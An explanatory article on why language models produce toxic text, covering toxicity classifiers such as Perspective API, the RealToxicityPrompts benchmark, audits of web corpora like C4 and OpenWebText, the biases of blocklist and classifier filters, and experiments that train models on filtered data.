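# Toxic output from non-toxic training data: what dataset audits and filtering experiments show

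## What toxicity is, how it is scored and how training data are filtered

In research on language models, toxic language means text that is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such text because they learn from enormous collections of human writing that include insults, slurs and threats. Many developers try to prevent this by removing toxic passages before training. Researchers have nonetheless documented models that produced abusive or otherwise harmful output after training on text that a toxicity filter would let through. What these cases prove depends on how the researchers defined "non-toxic", usually by a score from an automatic classifier.

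### How a model takes on the patterns of its corpus

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text, or corpus, receive higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1) over all T positions.

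Suppose the words "my neighbour is a" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "teacher" 60 times, "plumber" 30 times and "moron" 10 times. The loss on this phrase is lowest when the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss treats the insult the same way as the occupations. A model with these probabilities writes "moron" in one attempt out of ten on average, and the chance of at least one "moron" in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

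Real models generalise well beyond counting phrases, but training on probabilities alone still gives them no way to distinguish patterns that come from a word's meaning from patterns that come from social circumstances. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) illustrates this with the word "nurse", which occurs near "hospital" because of what it means and near "she" because of how society happens to divide jobs. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. The case for filtering needs only the weaker claim that the corpus determines which patterns a model learns, so a different corpus should produce a different model.

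*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that unprompted output from Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, was somewhat less toxic than the model's training text. With a prompt, the toxicity of the output rose with the toxicity of the prompt, and more steeply in larger models.

Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large corpus produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations in which an assistant stays polite. Developers can filter the data at either stage, since toxic text can enter at both.

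### What counts as toxic, and to whom

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Because this definition depends on how a reader reacts, readers may disagree about which comments are toxic.

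For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters for each comment. The raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, a higher share than for ordinary comments because the researchers picked more borderline ones. Other things equal, raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of other raters of calling a comment toxic, while the odds were lower among people who regularly saw others come under attack, possibly because they had grown used to it.

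Annotators' beliefs, as well as their experience, affect what they label toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) gave the same 15 posts to 641 people. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared members of the group that a post was about with outsiders. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders called more of them toxic. The labels therefore don't reflect a neutral standard, and "toxic" in any given experiment means whatever its classifier or annotators marked as toxic.

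### From a score to a filter

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Developers train it to predict the labels that people have given to a collection of comments. Perspective is one such classifier. Unitary trained its open-source alternative, Detoxify, on comment collections that Jigsaw had published, with labels from up to ten annotators. In the model card for *unbiased toxic roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, Unitary cautions that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic regardless of its author's tone or intent.

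Researchers dispute what a particular score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read Perspective's score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion unlike that of any real corpus. By a rough calculation, if half of all texts are toxic, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. In a corpus where only 2% are toxic, the same score would mean odds of about 1 to 12, or a probability near 8%.

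A filter can work without calibrated scores, since it needs only a ranking and a cut-off. Toxicity filtering removes every text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. The customary 0.5 has no special standing, though. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, the prevailing verdict on comments that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.7 was "not toxic". Practice varies accordingly:

- The experiments in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) include a filter that replaces texts with a Detoxify score above 0.25.
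- *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-cleaning tool, accepts texts below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can pass the cases in between to a language model for a second opinion.
- The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages, however toxic those documents were.

A blocklist is a cruder filter that removes any text containing a listed word, so it misses insults made of ordinary words and deletes harmless sentences that quote a slur. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight filtering approaches, including lists of banned websites and the use of trusted sources only. They also applied several filters to the same web pages. Among sentences that named Western men, a common blocklist removed 2.3% and Perspective removed 0.11%, although both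 have the same purpose. This kind of systematic examination of what a corpus contains or what a filter removes is called a dataset audit.

In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 100 million documents, 2% of which are toxic. A filter catches 80% of the toxic documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest.

| Invented figures | Toxic documents | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,000,000 | 98,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
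| Removed | 1,600,000 | 980,000 | 2,580,000 |
| Kept | 400,000 | 97,020,000 | 97,420,000 |

Filtering cuts the toxic share from 2% to about 0.4%, but 400,000 toxic documents remain, and 38% of the documents the filter deleted were harmless. A stricter threshold would leave fewer toxic documents, but a larger share of the deleted documents would be harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective systematically scores African American English and LGBTQ+ content too high and misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognize. They also report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so abuse further down a long page would not affect the result.

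### The standard test and what it found

Most measurements of toxic output derive from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score ranges. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, with an average length of about 12 tokens. They also scored the prompts themselves, classifying 21,744 as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores the continuations.

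Two numbers summarise the result. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the completions of one prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or more. Here is a miniature version with invented scores and four completions instead of 25:

| Prompt | Scores of four completions | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
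| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.12 | no |
| C | 0.20, 0.91, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.91 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.12 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.55, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Only three of the twelve completions are toxic. Both metrics are based on the worst of several completions, so they are much higher than the rate at which a user would see toxicity in a single reply.

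The benchmark became known for showing that language models can produce toxic text even from non-toxic prompts. On these prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, with a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues identified toxic text in the models' web training data as a likely source. Further training on non-toxic documents reduced GPT-2's toxicity but did not eliminate it.

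The 0.48 is the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts, so the average chance per completion may have been far below one half. If every prompt carried the same risk, 2.6% per completion would be enough to produce 0.48; because prompts differ, the true average was higher. The non-toxic prompts were also less ordinary than their label suggests. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only 21,744 of the openings used as prompts were, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, about a third, came from sentences that people had finished in a toxic way. Some of the innocuous prompts that most reliably led to abuse ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

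Gehman and colleagues describe CTRL-Wiki as the general model CTRL, whose pretraining data included OpenWebText, with a control token for Wikipedia style, although they also remark that CTRL-Wiki had trained on just Wikipedia. It reached a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts. This result shows that requesting encyclopaedic prose did not suppress toxicity, but it is poor evidence about a model trained only on an encyclopaedia.

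These figures are for base models from 2018 to 2020. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, generally answered non-toxic prompts with non-toxic text, while toxic prompts still led to toxic replies. Its percentages cannot be compared with the older ones, because it describes toxicity probability as the average score over all outputs. In the miniature example, that definition would give 24% instead of 67%.

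The benchmark is still in use. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses 1,200 of its toxic prompts to test models that reason step by step before answering, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) combines 1,199 of its hardest prompts with others from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Such tests measure how a model responds to provocation, and the results have little bearing on how it responds to innocuous prompts. ToxiGen, another common dataset, contains hostile statements about minorities that avoid obvious trigger words. *TriEval* (2026) borrows from ToxiGen's prompt design but uses a language model instead of Perspective to judge toxicity.

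Such replacements are now necessary because Perspective will go out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective's scores have also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts and found that the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. A toxicity figure from 2020 and one from 2023 may therefore differ only because Jigsaw retrained its classifier in between.

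Researchers have often used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the resulting model. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, an error in the classifier then goes unnoticed in both steps. If Perspective scores veiled insults as harmless, they stay in the corpus, the model learns them, and the test counts them as harmless again. Good scores from the classifier that did the filtering are therefore weak evidence that filtering works, but human ratings or an independent classifier can reveal what it missed.

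### The claim under test, and three meanings of "non-toxic"

The argument for filtering training data rests on the claims that toxic examples cause toxic output and that removing them is enough to prevent it. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because toxic examples may be a major cause but not the only one, and a filter may leave too many of them in the data. If a model produces abusive text after training on "non-toxic" data, this may show that removing every toxic example would not be enough, or only that the filter used missed too many. Readers need to know what "non-toxic" meant for that data to distinguish between these explanations.

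Training data that passed a filter may still contain missed toxicity, meaning toxic text that the filter scored as non-toxic. Much of this is implicit toxicity, which expresses hostility through stereotype or insinuation without slurs or profanity, as in the mild example "She's very articulate, for someone from that part of town." Classifiers can also miss toxicity in some languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10, while it scored the same insult in English at 0.97. A model that learns from such text is still learning from toxic examples, so its toxic output shows a weakness in the filter and is consistent with the claim that toxic training data cause toxic output. A better classifier might remove the problem.

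Some text is toxic only in context. "Couldn't agree more" is harmless by itself but toxic as a reply to "People like him shouldn't be allowed in here". Suvarna and colleagues added machine-written conversation around 4,302 posts to test the effect of context. The added conversation led annotators to label some benign posts about Muslims, Black people and women as toxic, while for the other groups it mostly changed labels from toxic to benign. Existing detection systems matched the judgments of members of the targeted group on 63.6% of posts overall and 59.6% of those with context. A filter that scores each comment separately cannot detect this kind of toxicity, but a model trained on whole conversations learns which replies follow which remarks, so the filter would have to score the whole exchange together.

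Another possibility is trait transfer, a change in a model's general behaviour caused by training text that does not itself display the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot on several thousand correct answers to arithmetic questions might cause it to write insults that it previously declined to write. No reader would find the answers offensive, alone or in context, and even a highly accurate toxicity classifier would have nothing to detect in them.

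## Audits of web corpora and of the filters applied to them

Filters leave some toxic text in real corpora, and dataset audits can estimate how much. Most audited corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. Even one snapshot is too large for people to read, so auditors score pages with a classifier, search them for listed words or draw a sample, and their estimates depend on the method they choose.

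### The first audits, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues looked for the source of GPT-2's toxicity in its training data. They ran Perspective over OpenWebText and OpenAI's original GPT-2 corpus, about 8 million documents each, and counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. The toxic share was 2.1% in OpenWebText and 4.3% in the GPT-2 corpus, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep offensive Reddit forums out of its corpus.

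Both corpora consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so Gehman and colleagues could look up where on Reddit many of the links had been posted. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3%, had been linked from forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access), and these documents were markedly more toxic than the rest. By matching the two corpora, they found that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared on the quarantined forum The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned forum WhiteRights. Documents from news sites with poor ratings for factual reliability were also more often toxic.

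Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, compared three ways of finding hate speech in Common Crawl. They took a random 1% of the files in the November and December 2020 snapshot and selected pages by language, which left 5,835,339 pages. HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02% of pages. DELIMIT, a neural classifier trained on social media, flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%, with at least three matches required per page.

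The totals are similar, but the methods flagged different pages. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a popular quality filter that ranks pages by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts their words. Among the third of pages most similar to Wikipedia, 0.42% had three or more sexual terms, compared with 1.36% of the whole sample. Hate speech barely declined, and by DELIMIT's count it rose slightly, to 5.77%. Hateful prose can be fluent and well edited, so selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia does not remove it.

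### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, on which Google trained its T5 models. C4's developers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, discarded pages that were too short or not in English, and applied a blocklist originally used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocompletions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist to examine the documents it had removed.

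The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. The auditors took 100,000 of the deleted documents and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the auditors read a sample of deleted documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

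Dodge and colleagues then estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets. C4's blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4, and Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on the corpus to serve speakers of that dialect poorly.

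Part of the gap may come from the method, because the dialect model and the blocklist both rely on vocabulary. The blocklist contains a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves. The dialect model is more likely to classify a document containing that word as African American English, and the blocklist filter is certain to delete it. The harm to the corpus is still the same whichever words cause the deletions.

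### Why the percentages do not compare

| Text | Unit | Detector and rule | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | document | Perspective, 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| GPT-2's corpus | document | Perspective, 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| BookCorpus (100,000 sentences) | sentence | Perspective, 0.5 or more | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl sample | page | HateSonar | 4.02% |
| Common Crawl sample | page | DELIMIT | 5.24% |
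| Common Crawl sample | page | hateful terms, 3 or more | 6.38% |
| Common Crawl sample | page | hateful terms, 1 or more | 17.78% |

The figures in this table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that novels are four times as toxic as web pages. The BookCorpus figure, which Gehman and colleagues calculated for the books used to train GPT-1, is based on sentences, and a single rude line of dialogue is enough to make a sentence toxic. The detectors also have different targets, since hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. The threshold can matter more than either of these differences. The word list flags 17.78% of the same Common Crawl pages if one match is enough, 6.38% if three are required, and 1.16% if ten are required.

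Toxic pages are also hard to count because they are rare and detectors make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of pages are toxic and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag about 2.8% of all pages (0.8% correctly and 1.98% wrongly), so most of the pages it flags will be harmless. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless pages, the total would be 1.0%. Audits differ by about this much, so their differences may come from the detectors as much as from the text. Still, in all of the audits, toxic documents are a small minority of English web text, probably a few in a hundred, and early filters left many of them in place.

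### Audits since 2025

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into three classes: safe, topical (neutral discussion of a harmful subject) and toxic (promotion of harm). For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that promotes racial hatred is toxic. They used these classes because a page that helps people recover from self-harm shares much of its vocabulary with one that encourages it. The scheme covers hate and violence, disinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

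Researchers wrote a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and used it to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus. They report that 2.1% to 4.1% of web corpora is toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% is topical, meaning that it discusses harmful subjects without being toxic itself. A filter that cannot tell them apart may therefore delete more useful text than harmful text.

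To check the labels, Mendu and colleagues had two experts classify 491 pages. The prompt caught 79% of the pages the experts called toxic, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worst on hate and violence, where it confused news reports that quote hateful statements with pages that endorse them. Perspective caught only 51% of the toxic pages, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold and scored each page in short pieces. Some of the pages it missed were fraud guides or disinformation, which its developers never meant it to detect. But it did little better, at 55%, on a public set of sentences limited to sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm.

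Language models used as judges also label benign text as toxic, so audits that rely on them may overcount toxic content. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that human annotators had considered benign. About half of the comments it wrongly called toxic contained no offensive term. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the comment "Yes you are." as toxic.

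All these audits used samples or fairly small corpora. In *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) argue that samples can miss rare clusters of toxic pages, so they built a search index of a whole training corpus. It covers the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, about 1.5 terabytes, as filtered by the Swiss project that produced the Apertus model. The index records every document in which a term occurs. Searching for a phrase and its misspelled variants takes less than two seconds and returns the surrounding text.

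An auditor can use such an index to check whether a particular slogan survived the filter and to read how people used it. The index cannot provide an overall toxicity rate, because the auditor has to know what to search for and will miss insults made of ordinary words.

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (August 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues took small samples from 11 open Chinese corpora and six yearly Common Crawl snapshots. An algorithm merged characters that often occur together into tokens, which let it find stock phrases without a fixed word list. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories with the help of web searches. The share of "polluted" tokens ranged from 0.50% in WuDao to 83.38% in the Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. In Chinese Common Crawl, it rose from 35% in 2021 to 80% in 2026, with a dip in between.

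These numbers measure "pollution" rather than toxicity. Pollution here means phrases from pornography, gambling, gaming and video sites, plus meaningless fragments. The percentages also cover only tokens of at least three Chinese characters. Most Chinese words are shorter, so the count over-represents the repetitive slogans of spam pages. Zhang and colleagues note that toxicity usually depends on the sentence and needs other methods. They also show that harmless words can form a harmful phrase. In their example, the word for "Philippines" and a word that can mean "apply for a PhD" together name an online gambling brand.

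### What recent open corpora filter

Developers have no common standard for filtering toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey is the broadest overview, but they chose most of their 55 reports from the rankings of two older language-understanding benchmarks, so it may represent the newest models less well. Many developers filter by web address first, because they can reject a site without processing its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. RefinedWeb's developers found that common blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms.

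One widely used list, UT1, originally served to control internet access in schools. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduced a new version of OSCAR, its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. What developers do with the list varies:

- The developers of *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, use UT1 to label adult sites but remove none of them. They leave that decision to the user because the list contains so many errors, a policy they took over from the 2023 release of OSCAR.
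- *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the opposite choice. Its developers blocked every site on UT1, every site where banned expressions appeared on more than a small share of pages, and the whole of the forum 5ch. They accepted the loss of many harmless sites in order to catch more harmful ones.

OSCAR's policy of labelling sites rather than removing them helps explain why it came last in the Chinese audit, since Zhang and colleagues examined the same 2023 release. Adult content made up 76% of the tokens they counted. A developer who removes the labelled sites before training will have a different corpus from one who doesn't, though both corpora are called OSCAR.

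Filters that block web addresses miss abuse on respectable sites, such as in the comments below a news article. Some developers, including the Apertus team, therefore also score the text for toxicity. Dolma, an open English corpus, comes with a fast toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data.

### What the filters miss and whom they affect

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) followed up Stranisci and Hardmeier's filter comparison by auditing four filters: a list of slurs, the C4 blocklist, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a neural model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It compared these with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while it is in use. It tested them all on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents that mentioned a gender or a region of origin.

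All four filters passed 257,210 of these sentences. MD-Judge, one of the guardrails, classified 2,948 of them (1.1%) as toxic or demeaning to a group. That is the best available count of the toxic sentences that four common filters all miss, but it may be too high. The researchers asked two annotators about 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail and 88.5% of those flagged by a filter. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

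Those retention rates do not carry over to a whole corpus, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two annotators, both linguistics students, agreed only moderately. They also judged whether to remove the text rather than whether it was toxic, and a person may well want to keep a hostile political opinion in a corpus for balance.

The audit also compared groups, using only sentences that had set off at least one of the four filters. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The blocklist therefore accounts for more of the flags in some groups than in others, but the percentages are not deletion rates for everything written about these groups.

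The most extreme result was for Central Americans: the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 8.1% for the Dolma classifier and 0.4% for HateBERT. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as erasure of a marginalised group. Another possible explanation is that many of the sentences came from pornographic sites, since the blocklist consists of sexual vocabulary and two of the guardrails flagged more than 95% of the same sentences. If so, the filter would be working as intended, and the problem would be how people write about Central Americans on the web.

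### Hostile text that scores as harmless

Classifiers miss some abuse because it doesn't look abusive on the surface. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) collected roughly 3,000 such texts from 45,000 social media posts with human ratings. They selected posts that most annotators had found offensive to some group, then took those with the lowest Perspective scores until the average matched that of random Reddit posts, about 0.17. Perspective had given a score of 0.1 to one of them, a joke with the punchline that an African, unlike a bench, cannot support a family. All the posts scored below 0.5, the customary threshold, so a filter using it would keep them.

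Han and Tsvetkov then trained a classifier to imitate Perspective. It recognised 97.2% of overtly offensive posts and 1.2% of veiled ones. The second figure was expected to be low because the researchers had picked the veiled posts for their low scores, and it does not measure how common such text is on the web. The collection had about as many veiled posts as posts that Perspective scored above 0.8, but its compilers had sought out subtle hostility.

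Relabeling training examples only partly fixed the classifier. Starting from 100 known veiled posts, Han and Tsvetkov identified the training examples that had contributed most to the mistakes and changed their labels. The retrained classifier caught 51.1% of veiled posts, but it misjudged 12.4% of harmless posts, up from 0.4%, and would discard about the same share of harmless text if used to filter a corpus. A version trained with correct labels throughout still missed 24% of the veiled posts.

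Length also hides toxicity. Developers built most toxicity classifiers for short comments, but documents in a web corpus may run to thousands of words. Even if a classifier reads a whole page, and not just the opening as Perspective did, the rest of the text can outweigh a short burst of abuse. If a forum page has 39 sentences that each score 0.05 and one threat that scores 0.95, the average is 0.07, well below any usual threshold.

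Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the threat, but it would also make long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake. If every harmless sentence has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page of 40 sentences has a 33% chance of at least one. A blocklist works the same way, because a single listed word is enough to remove a document. C4's blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, which fits this pattern. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the ones that stayed about 430.

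The filter scores a document as a whole, but a language model learns to predict every token in it, so the model learns from the threat in sentence 27 just as it would if the threat stood alone. Filtering sentence by sentence would avoid this problem, but it would leave gaps in the text and lose the context that some toxicity depends on.

### From prevalence to behaviour

Even a rough estimate of how much of a corpus is toxic is useful to a developer. The 2.1% estimated for OpenWebText amounts to about 170,000 documents, more than enough for a model to learn patterns of abuse. Knowing where those documents came from also helps a developer decide which sources to drop.

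The share of toxic text in a corpus is a poorer predictor of how the model will behave. GPT-2's corpus had twice the toxic share of OpenWebText, but Gehman and colleagues found similar levels of unprompted toxicity in GPT-2 and in CTRL, whose training data included OpenWebText. GPT-1, which was trained on books, produced toxic text in fewer attempts than either. The three models differ in size and in much of their other training data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

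Even in principle, the prevalence of abuse in a corpus also doesn't determine how a model will respond to a given prompt, because the model learns which text tends to follow which. For example, two corpora could each contain 1,000 conversations, 25 with insulting openings and 975 with polite ones, and each have 20 abusive replies, a prevalence of 2%. In corpus A, all the abusive replies follow insulting openings, while in corpus B they all follow polite ones. A model that reproduced the frequencies in A would answer insults with abuse 80% of the time and polite remarks never. A model that reproduced those in B would answer a polite remark with abuse in 2.1% of attempts, which gives a 40% chance of at least one abusive reply in 25 attempts.

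Some harmful patterns occur outside toxic documents. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted the emotionally charged words in paragraphs that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same tendency, linking Arabs to unfavourable answers and Jews to favourable ones. Dodge and colleagues did not prove that the corpus caused the model's bias. Such a difference is an average over many paragraphs, so filtering out every openly hostile one would not necessarily eliminate it.

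Luccioni and Viviano asked whether curation would be enough, since a model might combine several innocuous examples into something undesirable. Testing this requires training a model on a corpus with the toxic documents removed, because counting those documents does not show what a model would generate without them.

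## Language models trained on filtered web text

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups trained language models on web text after removing toxic documents, then measured how often the models still wrote toxic text. Most of the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and none had received the later training that makes modern chatbots polite. The experiments are still informative because the researchers compared models that differed mainly in their training data, so a difference in output probably comes from the filter or from chance.

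### Further training on non-toxic documents

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues tested the idea with less compute by further training an existing model instead of training a new one. They took the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained it on the 2% of OpenWebText documents with the lowest Perspective scores. There were about 150,000 of these documents, and none scored above 0.032. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 on the same number of documents from the toxic end of the ranking. The table gives each model's toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25.

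| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 after non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 after toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

(These figures come from the first version of the paper, in which some GPT-2 results are 0.01 lower than in the final one.)

Training on the non-toxic documents more than halved toxicity on non-toxic prompts. The model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 18.0 to 18.6, so it lost little general ability. Blocking GPT-2 from generating any word on a list of profanities and slurs had a much smaller effect, lowering the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.42.

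GPT-2 still produced toxic text after further training on clean documents, but this is weak evidence against filtering a corpus before training. The model had already trained on roughly 340,000 toxic documents, more than twice the number of clean documents used in that further training. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some of the earlier text, or that toxic examples are especially hard to unlearn.

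Larger models are harder to detoxify through further training. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with five models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same corpus. Their initial toxicity probabilities over all prompts were between 57% and 59%, which suggests that toxicity depended on the data rather than model size. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered the probability by 20 percentage points for the smallest model but by only 10 for the largest.

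Wang and colleagues reduced toxicity more by training each model on its own output than by training it on filtered web pages. They had each model generate 100,000 documents, then trained it on the half with the lowest Perspective scores. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this reduced toxicity probability from 59% to 37%, while training on the filtered web pages reduced it to 43%.

Wang and colleagues also trained that model on comments from a public Jigsaw collection that human annotators had labelled non-toxic. Its toxicity probability rose slightly, to 61%. They suspect that the comments caused the rise, because their average Perspective score was much higher than that of the text the model had generated itself. Annotators limited to a yes-or-no label can pass a comment that is curt or mildly hostile, so the labels may have missed some toxicity. The rise is small enough to be chance,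 but the training clearly did not make the model less toxic.

### Filtering C4 before training

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind avoided having to make a model unlearn toxic text by filtering the corpus before training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, after removing every document with a Perspective toxicity score above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, all far below the customary 0.5. C4's developers had already applied their blocklist, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents, about 2.2 million, scored 0.5 or more. The strictest filter removed about 287 million documents, roughly 130 times as many as a threshold of 0.5 would have removed.

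| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Removing 15% of the training documents cut the probability of toxic output on non-toxic prompts by more than a third, and the strictest filter cut it by more than 60%. But the model trained with the strictest filter still produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts, as scored by Perspective. This may partly be imitation, because a toxic prompt supplies vocabulary and a tone that the model can continue even if little of either appeared in its training data.

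Some of the remaining toxicity was an artefact of the test. The benchmark stops each completion after 20 tokens, sometimes mid-word, and the first letters of a harmless word can spell a rude one. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with completions of up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.37 for the unfiltered model and 0.04 for the most strictly filtered one.

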